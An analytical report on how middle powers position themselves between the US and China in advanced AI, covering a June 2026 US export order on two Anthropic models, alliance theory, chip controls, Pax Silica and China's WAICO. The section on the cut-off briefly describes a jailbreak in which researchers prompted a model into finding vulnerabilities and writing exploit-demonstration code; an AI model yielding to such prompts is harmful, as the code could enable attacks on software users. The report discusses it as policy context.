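# Middle powers between the United States and China in the competition over advanced AI

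## Who the middle powers are and what they depend on

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Every other country uses those systems on terms that a foreign company or its government can change. Writers on the subject call the more influential of these countries "middle powers", a term from international relations, and disagree about what they should do. Some want them to side with the United States or China, while others want them to keep working with both. Still others want them to use the parts of the chip industry they host as bargaining leverage, build a leading system together, or focus on using what others build. The dispute gained a concrete example in June 2026, when an American order cut foreign users off from two leading models for nearly three weeks.

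### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco company Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everybody but kept its older models available.

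An export control forbids transferring certain goods, software or technology to foreigners without a government licence. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so the order could apply to a French engineer in California. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

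The government cited national security in a letter that gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested whether eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration, and all of them could. If this is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get elsewhere, but this is Anthropic's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

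The government let a set of US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the release to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also trained a new filter against the Amazon technique and promised US agencies early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

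Middle powers may be more exposed than the nineteen days suggest. Because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, the order hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, which gave Washington a domestic reason to settle quickly. If a company could verify nationality, the government could keep foreigners out with much less harm to Americans.

Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was giving governments and institutions in fifteen more partner countries access to Mythos (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* puts the number of organisations at about 150, in fields such as energy, water and health, and lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among the countries.

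The European Commission objected first, warning on 14 June that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A day later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for quick measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Britain lobbied for an exemption, but Washington's answer was "zero chance", according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026).

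The G7 leaders were meeting that week at Évian in France. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued there that shared access was in both sides' "mutual interest" (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). President Macron said more bluntly that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. Delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use the restricted models (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). The summit ended without a binding agreement on either idea.

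Foreign access still varied by model after the controls ended. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it in September. The institute tests new models for dangerous abilities before release. Politico's sources said that later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

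Virkkunen's remarks are part of a wider call for "sovereign AI", meaning enough national control over AI that no foreign government or firm can cut it off or dictate its use. Europeans who share this aim disagree about how to achieve it. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with the United States on models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by data-centre investments and credible trade threats.

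### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria: material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and whether a state describes itself as a middle power. Writers on AI have often used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject this narrower definition because it leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties on AI providers that are among the most demanding in the paper's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

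Their own definition of an AI middle power is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model during its development, but whose market, regional influence or regulation still affects how others deploy models. They define "frontier" using the threshold in a 2025 California law, a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations. A chip that sustains 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train general-purpose models, but the estimated computation for both companies' models is below the threshold.

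Japan could cross this fixed line and still depend on American chips as much as it does now. Noetra, a Japanese consortium building models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. At the same assumed speed, those chips would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in six weeks, and Japan would no longer count as a middle power by this test.

A broader definition is more useful for questions of strategy. It defines a middle power as any state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect how AI develops or is governed. This includes Taiwan and the Netherlands because of what their factories make, and India because of its size. The European Union is not a state, but it legislates and spends as a bloc, and most writers count it alongside its members.

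### The layers of AI production

An AI product depends on a chain of industries, and different countries lead at different steps. A step is a chokepoint if one or a few suppliers control it and buyers cannot quickly replace them.

The supply chain begins with minerals. Chips and the equipment around them need high-purity silicon, copper, gallium, germanium and rare earths. China has the strong position at this layer because it refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all primary gallium.

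Allies of the United States matter most in chip-making tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips on silicon wafers. The German firm Zeiss makes the machines' optics. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other equipment and many of the chemicals and wafers, while American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in several other steps. The Netherlands and Japan do not have sole control over exports of their companies' tools, because the United States uses its foreign direct product rule to extend its export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, including some of this equipment.

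AI chips depend on three kinds of firm. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train and run AI models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, along with most of the world's other leading-edge processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. China has its own designers and factories, chiefly Huawei and SMIC, but US export controls deny them the best tools.

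Data centres hold thousands of chips and need a great deal of electricity. "Compute" refers to the chips and data centres together. American companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, own much of the capacity outside China, including many sites outside the United States, so building data centres at home removes only part of a middle power's dependence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Noetra's cluster will run on Nvidia processors and so remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

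American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models over the internet but keep the trained parameters to themselves, which made the June order quick to carry out. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. No government can switch off a copy that a user already holds, though the user still depends on the developer for the next version. Brookings describes the Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for a middle power to build another general-purpose model.

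Control is loosest in applications, the products that use models in hospitals, factories or offices. Within applications, Brookings sees the most realistic opening for middle powers in industrial and "physical" AI, such as robotics. American platforms are less entrenched there, but China is already strong. It accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan. Middle powers are therefore advised to concentrate on areas such as power grids, health systems and ports, where a buyer may refuse a Chinese controller at any price.

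### What different middle powers hold

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Germany hold positions in the chip supply chain. These positions are the hardest assets for others to reproduce, because each rests on decades of specialised engineering. They are also the assets most closely tied to American technology and, for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, to American military protection.

The Gulf states, Norway and Canada can offer capital and energy. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have large state investment funds and cheap power. Norway has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and abundant hydropower, and Canada has hydropower, gas, uranium and large pension funds. A data-centre builder can usually find money or a site in another country, so a refusal from any one of these countries would more often delay a project than stop it.

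The main asset of the EU, India and Brazil is their people, as customers and as workers. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers and a record of making foreign technology firms change their conduct. India has more than 1.4 billion people and a very large software workforce, and Brazil is the biggest market in Latin America. Their influence depends on whether companies would rather accept their conditions than lose the sales.

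Britain and Canada have research talent. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and much of the early work on modern neural networks came out of Toronto and Montreal. This talent is a limited asset because researchers can move abroad and their employers can be sold to foreign owners. DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, an American company.

### The size of the gap

The gap between the United States and China is widest in private AI investment. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, as cited by Brookings, puts 2025 investment at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, more than 23 to one. The Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding, so the ratio exaggerates the American lead. The quality of China's models also suggests that its developers have more than a twenty-third of the resources available to American developers.

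Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Not all of that is for AI, some of it pays for sites abroad, and the total excludes Chinese companies and all other American ones. Europe's main public response is a tender, opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or very large data centres. It offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion is about $35 billion, a twentieth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026 alone.

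For compute, Winter-Levy says only that the United States and China command "a large share" of the world's total. Any country's percentage depends on how one counts. An American-owned data centre in the Gulf is Gulf compute by location and American compute by ownership, and US export rules govern its supply of replacement Nvidia chips. In a crisis, ownership and export rules would probably matter more than location.

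The field looks most open when measured by the number of notable models. South Korea's science ministry, using a list from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. South Korea added four more in the first half of 2026. The list counts all notable models equally, regardless of capability, and Brookings rates the Korean models below the leading American and Chinese systems. Even so, eight in a year is striking for a country with a small fraction of either leader's resources.

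## Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging in theory

Scholars of international relations describe three ways a state can respond when another becomes much stronger. It can balance, by building up its own strength or joining others to limit the strongest or most threatening power. It can bandwagon, by joining that power for safety or reward. Or it can hedge, by keeping working ties with rival powers so that it can survive losing access to one or backing the wrong one. Scholars developed these ideas mainly with armies and alliances in mind, so applying them to AI requires some care.

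### Balancing against power

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument for balancing in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He described international politics as anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state must therefore secure its own survival before it can safely pursue wealth or influence. Joining the strongest power is dangerous because nobody can protect a state if that power turns on it. Waltz concluded that secondary states with a free choice "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them" (quoted in Schweller, *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994). He thought the weaker side would also appreciate them more.

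A state can balance internally, by building up its own strength, or externally, by forming alliances. Waltz (2000) observed that states rely on both when there are more than two great powers. In AI, a national programme to train a model could count as internal balancing, and a treaty to pool chips with neighbours as external balancing, provided the aim is to limit what a stronger power can do.

The political scientist Layne uses "leash-slipping" to describe states that do not expect the dominant power to attack them but build up their military so that they can run an independent foreign policy. Many calls for sovereign AI fit this description better than Waltz's. Virkkunen's appeal, for example, was a response to the June cut-off.

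### Balancing against threat

Stephen Walt, who studied under Waltz at Berkeley, told the Fletcher Security Review that he had found historical alliances that did not fit his teacher's theory. The Cold War was an obvious difficulty because the United States and its allies were considerably stronger than the Soviet bloc, yet most of those allies did not move to the weaker side.

Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, argued that states balance against threats rather than power alone. How threatening a state is also depends on how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. The Soviet Union was weaker overall than the United States, but its neighbours had more reason to fear it. Walt found balancing far more common than bandwagoning, which he expected mainly from weak states, from states with no credible allies, and near the end of a war whose winner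 was already clear. He also found that foreign aid by itself did little to change which side a state took.

Three of Walt's four factors apply well to AI. Aggregate power includes chips and investment, offensive capability includes models that find exploitable software flaws, and a government reveals something about its intentions by how it treats foreign customers. Proximity applies poorly, because a cyberattack can come from any distance. A country's dependence on a supplier probably matters more than how far away the supplier is.

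### Bandwagoning for profit

Schweller objected that Walt's method could not show how common bandwagoning is. Walt studied how states respond to serious external threats, and every state in his two regions, the Middle East and Southwest Asia after the Second World War, faced such a threat. His count therefore left out unthreatened states that joined the stronger side for gain.

Schweller argued that states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains. Because balancing usually requires much more sacrifice than bandwagoning, he expected bandwagoning to be more common than Waltz or Walt did. In 1806, for example, Napoleon enlarged Bavaria, Baden, Hesse-Darmstadt and Württemberg with territory from tiny German states, and the four joined him willingly. States may also join a power because they think it represents the future. Schweller believed that Sputnik won over more countries than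 Soviet military pressure ever could, and an impressive AI release might have a similar effect.

Weak states can still join the stronger side out of fear. Carter (2022) found that they ally with aggressive neighbours when they face an external threat, especially during political strife at home.

Schweller's own theory starts from how much a state wants to change its position. It scores a state's interest as *x* − *y*, where *x* is how much the state would sacrifice to gain more of what it values and *y* is how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has. Schweller calls states with a strongly negative score "lions", which balance or leave others to do so, and states with a strongly positive score "wolves", which take great risks to expand. "Lambs" score a little below zero. They will sacrifice little for either purpose, so they appease, follow the trend or keep their distance. "Jackals"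 score a little above zero and follow a wolf for a share of its gains. However, a country that would sacrifice a lot both to keep what it has and to gain more gets the same score as one that would sacrifice nothing for either, though the two would behave very differently.

A leading power can also drive its followers away. Schweller argues that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. A government that cuts its partners off from AI runs a similar but smaller risk.

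### Hedging and indecision

Many states neither resist a strong power nor join it. Kuik, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, describes their behaviour as a search for insurance when stakes and uncertainty are both high. A hedging state visibly tries not to take sides. It spreads its economic and strategic ties so that no partner can exploit its dependence. It also adopts opposing policies, such as deferring to a power on one issue and defying it on another, so that it has a fallback if relations sour. In *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, Kuik (2025) reports growing agreement among scholars that "hedging" describes middle states' policy towards China better than "balancing" or "bandwagoning", though as a leading proponent of the concept he is not a neutral judge of its success.

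Governments almost never say they are hedging, because doing so would signal distrust of the country concerned. They prefer words such as "non-aligned" or "independent". Observers therefore have to infer hedging from conduct, and some dismiss it as indecision.

States may deliberately delay a commitment. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that they do not yet know which AI technologies, rules or alliances will prevail, and that committing early could lock them into the wrong ones. But governments also fail to act when they should. A review in E-International Relations of Schweller's later book, *Unanswered Threats*, describes "underbalancing", in which states decline to respond to a growing threat even after most parties can see it. The two can look identical for years, and the practical difference is whether the government uses the time to build a fallback.

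Some hedgers are also swing states, which could credibly move their support, purchases or supplies from one AI power to the other. Schweller notes that such a state can act as a balancer, keeping the rivals evenly matched, or as a kingmaker, giving its support to whichever rival offers more.

### Tests for a state's AI policy

Every country buys foreign technology, so a purchase alone is weak evidence of whether a government is balancing, bandwagoning or hedging. What the government gave up, and what it would still have if its supplier cut it off, are better evidence.

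| Behaviour | Test | Evidence against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | The state pays more, or accepts a weaker product, to make at home something a stronger power could withhold | The stronger power can still stop the home-made version, for example by refusing chips |
| External balancing | Several states commit money, chips or joint retaliation to limit a stronger power's control over them | Members can leave at no cost, or the stronger power can veto the project |
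| Bandwagoning | The state accepts one power's terms and gives up dealings with its rival or some freedom of action | The state made an ordinary purchase and conceded nothing |
| Hedging | The state pays to keep ties with rival powers and could run essential services if either cut it off | All the ties depend on one supplier, or nobody has tried the fallback |
| Indecision | Ministries and firms choose suppliers separately, and nobody has planned for a cut-off | A plan and a budget existed before any crisis |

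To tell whether a state bandwagoned for safety or for profit, an observer can check whether its concession followed a threat or an offer.

### An invented example

Suppose an invented country, Valdria, buys 20,000 American AI chips and agrees in return to remove Chinese equipment from its data centres. Its hospitals and tax office run a Chinese open-weight model on the American chips. Valdria also pays a sixth of the cost of a computing centre shared with five neighbours.

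Valdria is bandwagoning with the United States in chips, because it gave up Chinese suppliers to get American ones. It is not bandwagoning with China in models, because it conceded nothing by downloading a free model. It is hedging in models only if it also keeps another developer's model ready and its hospitals have practised switching. The shared centre is external balancing if the six governments have made binding commitments to reduce foreign control.

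If Washington stops selling chips to the whole region, Valdria's hospitals can keep using their model on the chips they have. But if the shared centre also runs on American chips, it will decline along with Valdria's own data centres as the hardware ages, leaving Valdria insured against losing a model but not against losing chips.

*Explaining Hedging* (Kuik 2024) finds a similar mixture in Malaysia's relations with the two powers. Malaysia is neutral overall, but its defence partnership with the United States is much closer than the one with China, while its diplomatic and development ties with China are more varied. To give such a country a single label, an analyst has to decide which field matters most. For AI, there is a strong case for choosing chips, because every model needs them to run.

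### Whether followers have time to respond

Balancing limits a leading power because other states resist its growth. But resistance takes time, because governments have to notice the change, agree on a response and build what it requires. If AI comes to do most of the research that improves AI, the developer with the best system may also improve its system fastest. Its lead could then grow too large to challenge before other countries have responded.

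A simple model shows what must be true for this argument to hold. Let *A* be a developer's capability, and suppose it grows each year by *kA<sup>p</sup>*, where *k* and *p* are fixed numbers. Start the leader at 2 and the follower at 1, and set *k* at 0.25. If *p* is 1, both grow by a quarter each year and the leader stays twice as capable. If *p* is 2, the leader is 2.4 times as capable after one year and 3.2 times after two. If *p* is 0.5, the ratio falls to about 1.8 after two years. The lead widens in relative terms only if *p* is above 1, so better AI must raise the percentage rate of improvement as well as the absolute amount.

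Alliances between countries that are behind in AI would help less than alliances do in war, because armies can fight side by side but combining two mediocre models does not produce an excellent one. These countries would need to pool chips and researchers early enough to train a better system together.

Balancing can fail even when the leader's advantage is not growing. After the Cold War, the other major powers together had the economic means to balance against the United States, but they did not combine to do so. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the American lead made the attempt prohibitively costly, an explanation discussed in the journal issue *World Out of Balance* (2011). Campbell's *Revisionist Economic Prebalancers and Status Quo Bandwagoners* (2014) describes a related "unipolar threshold" beyond which a state is so powerful that others stop balancing and start to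 bandwagon. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could carry a country past that threshold quickly.

Waltz later argued that nuclear weapons greatly changed how some states protect themselves, but that states still had to look after their own security. AI might likewise change the means of competition without ending it. But the comparison fails if AI gives one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a state with a much larger one, whereas a country with a decisive strategic advantage could overcome such deterrents, and other states could no longer protect themselves.

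Another reply is that the lead might not last. A trained model is a file that a spy or employee can copy, and competitors may reproduce the leader's results. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) put the leading open models about half a year behind the best models in July 2025 and argued that secrecy achieves little if others quickly replicate and release what a country hides. Tran cites a lag of five to twelve months on benchmarks.

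Neither reply is enough by itself. A country with few chips could use a copied model but still not match the leader's pace of research. A country that stays six months behind can also fall further behind in capability if progress speeds up. AI Frontiers adds that if misuse became harmful enough, even China might have to publish fewer models.

Progress may also plateau. Shortages of chips or electricity, or research problems that become harder as AI improves, could push *p* below 1. Followers would then catch up, and governments would have enough time to balance.

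### What each theory predicts

If Waltz is right, middle powers will resist whichever country leads. Since the United States leads in AI, countries with a free choice should build their own systems, combine with one another or lean towards China, and they should do so more as the American lead grows. If they instead relied more on American AI as that lead widened, and made no effort to reduce their dependence, that would be evidence against his theory.

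Walt's theory predicts that countries will respond differently depending on which power they fear more. Those that regard China as the greater danger should stay close to the United States even though it is stronger. The theory also implies that governments will move away from Washington more after American threats or cut-offs than after the release of a stronger American model, and that cheap access to chips or models will do little by itself to win them over. In *Hedging on Hegemony*, Walt expects a Chinese bid to dominate Asia to fail and wants Washington to help its Asian partners balance against China.

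Schweller would expect such offers to matter a lot. Countries that want a higher position would join whichever power promises one, while satisfied countries would stay with the side that protects the existing order. He would also expect more countries to join a side as it starts to look like the winner.

Kuik's work suggests that most middle states will keep ties with both powers and call the policy something other than hedging. Whether they keep doing so depends on how directly they feel threatened and whether they have a patron they can trust. Malaysia and Vietnam hedge even though both have claims in the disputed South China Sea, while Australia, which has none, balances against China. This is hard to explain with Walt's theory, which gives Malaysia and Vietnam more reason to balance because they are nearer to China.

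Middle powers' options also depend on what the leading powers will sell. AI Frontiers expects middle powers to need a patron if Washington and Beijing both reserve their best models for trusted partners, and to be able to deal with both if the two compete for customers.

If a lead in advanced AI were self-reinforcing, middle powers that saw it coming should balance harder while they could still catch up, then join the leader or give up once they could not. Governments that joined the leader early in return for rewards, while their own projects still had a realistic chance, would fit Schweller's theory better.

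## What states have chosen since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. China could have avoided the limits on tools by buying more from Japan and the Netherlands, so Washington pressed both countries to adopt similar rules. Since then governments have also had to decide which AI partnerships to join and which countries' models to use. These decisions are a first test of the theories, although most are recent and many required governments to give up little.

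### Chip controls

Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with the United States in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. In March Japan's trade ministry announced licence requirements for 23 types of chip-making equipment, which took effect on 23 July. The requirements cover machines that clean silicon wafers, deposit thin films on them, and print and etch circuit patterns. Exporters need an individual licence to sell these machines to China, while sales to 42 friendly countries and territories go through a simpler procedure. The ministry said it had no particular country in mind.

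Japan's export controls are stronger evidence of alignment than a purchase would be, because Japanese companies lost sales. The loss was limited, since Chinese factories bought many older Japanese tools that need no licence. By early 2024 China was taking about half of Japan's exports of chip-making equipment. Japan also accepted some risk of retaliation. In July 2023 China announced its own controls on gallium and germanium. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, treats these as a sign that China can use its dominance in minerals to put pressure on other countries.

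South Korea had more to lose because its companies own factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian. The factories use American equipment, so the 2022 rules could have stopped the companies from maintaining and upgrading them. Seoul sought exemptions from the American controls instead of adopting controls like Japan's. Washington granted the exemptions for a year, then extended them indefinitely in October 2023.

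In August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw this open-ended permission at the end of the year. It then approved equipment shipments for 2026 only. The companies still have their Chinese factories, but Washington can now ask for concessions each time the permission comes up for renewal. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, South Korean firms have also limited memory chip sales to China and upgrades to their plants there after direct American pressure.

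For countries that only buy AI chips, the problem was instead how many the United States would let them have. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain, could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. About 120 countries in between were limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and companies that passed security checks could get separate allowances.

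The middle tier included Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states, all of which Washington regarded as partners. The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one. The European Commission objected. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Governments in the middle tier no longer faced a published limit, but they had to negotiate with Washington case by case. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the withdrawal, and the Gulf states were the first to make large deals.

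### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates had begun making concessions before the tiers existed. Washington extended its chip licensing to the Gulf in 2023, partly out of concern that chips or know-how would pass to China. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology firms. At the end of 2023 its chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42's investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42.

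In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of chips. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Six months later, in November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

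Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received permission to buy the same number on the same day. Its chief executive had said it would not buy Huawei equipment, but the rest of the kingdom remains free to deal with China. Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and the state oil company Aramco has installed a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, in its own data centre.

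The UAE has since received further rewards. In June 2026 it held its first three-way economic dialogue with the United States and Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The United States also relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline listed in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

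Bilal Baloch, writing for the Atlantic Council, instead compares the Gulf states to India under Nehru, which declined to join either side in the Cold War, because they deal with both American AI companies and Chinese hardware suppliers. He also stresses their wealth. Gulf sovereign funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Baloch is a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture capital fund, so he has a stake in the region's prospects.

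Baloch's description fits Saudi Arabia better than the UAE, whose main AI company gave up Chinese hardware to get American chips. He concedes that the Gulf states, even with their money, must still buy chips and frontier models from the United States or China.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and models. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. The first signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*. Taiwan took part in the discussions but has not signed.

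The Elcano Royal Institute found no new chip policy in the declaration and read it as a political message. It thought Washington was separating "allies", which help to build the supply chain and would have priority in a crisis, from "clients", which could still buy American products but on Washington's terms. India was absent, in the institute's view, because it held no leading position at any critical step in the supply chain.

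That explanation soon stopped fitting the membership. India signed in February 2026, and Paraguay and El Salvador, neither of which has an important role in advanced chips, had signed by the end of June. As membership grew, a signature became weaker evidence that a country was one of Washington's "allies" in Elcano's sense.

The Netherlands joined the first meeting as a "non-signing partner" and signed in 2026, although it was still disputing American limits on what ASML may sell and service in China. The EU signed in late June after France initially opposed it, according to Brookings. Critics feared that the EU would lose some freedom to set its own export controls and chip policy. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the decision as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty.

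The timing complicates that argument. The Commission announced its signature on 25 June, when the American order against foreign users of Anthropic's models was still in force. Ten days earlier, the Commission's vice-president had called for less dependence on foreign technology. Brookings suggests that countries still align with Washington because middle powers have built no comparable framework of their own.

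Members also have reason to doubt that the rules will apply equally. While the United States was asking partners to coordinate their export controls, it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. The analyst Pablo Chavez, quoted by Christopher Cytera in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, describes this policy as imposing discipline on the coalition while making exceptions for the United States.

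Brookings counted 24 signatories in early September. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported that a wider group of 35 countries had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. That statement expresses a shared vision and commits its signatories to even less.

### China's rival organisation

On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia and Pakistan are among the Asian members.

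WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica. Its founding agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to international cooperation on AI, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported. The UN secretary-general attended the signing, although WAICO is outside the UN system.

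China's AI governing body clearly appeals to poorer countries. Xi Jinping promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), and Chinese developers already offer capable open-weight models. A government with little money for computing may get more practical help from the training and models than from a partnership on chip supply chains.

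### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June, and the country became a founding member of WAICO in July. At the Shanghai conference that followed, President Tokayev sat beside Xi and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

Kazakhstan divides its diplomacy between the United States and China more evenly than its technology. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes American technology as supplying the country's chips, the foundations of its models and much of its planned cloud capacity. Both national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models build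 on weights that Meta published. A planned $10 billion data-centre development with the American company Firebird is to hold 100,000 processors. China also supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI technology, but RUSI finds the full extent of its role harder to establish.

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling countries that signing Pax Silica is a commitment they cannot combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that Washington was preparing to make partners pick sides, according to The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Reuters could not determine when officials would send the letter or whether they would change it first.

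The wording could also affect countries that have nothing to do with WAICO. As Brookings notes, Washington could call a joint programme among Europe, Japan and South Korea "duplicative". A government that wanted to build one would then have to ask whether it could stay in Pax Silica.

Kemelova (2026), in *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*, lists Qatar as another founder of WAICO. If so, Qatar also belongs to both groups. But Reuters in August and RUSI on 22 October described Kazakhstan as the only country in both. Kazakhstan was still in both groups on 22 October, more than two months after the draft became public.

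### October and November 2026

Washington has begun to build a closer group within Pax Silica. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with nine other members: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. They agreed to cooperate on protecting sensitive technologies and to set up working groups, whose proposed topics include supply chains and the security of advanced AI.

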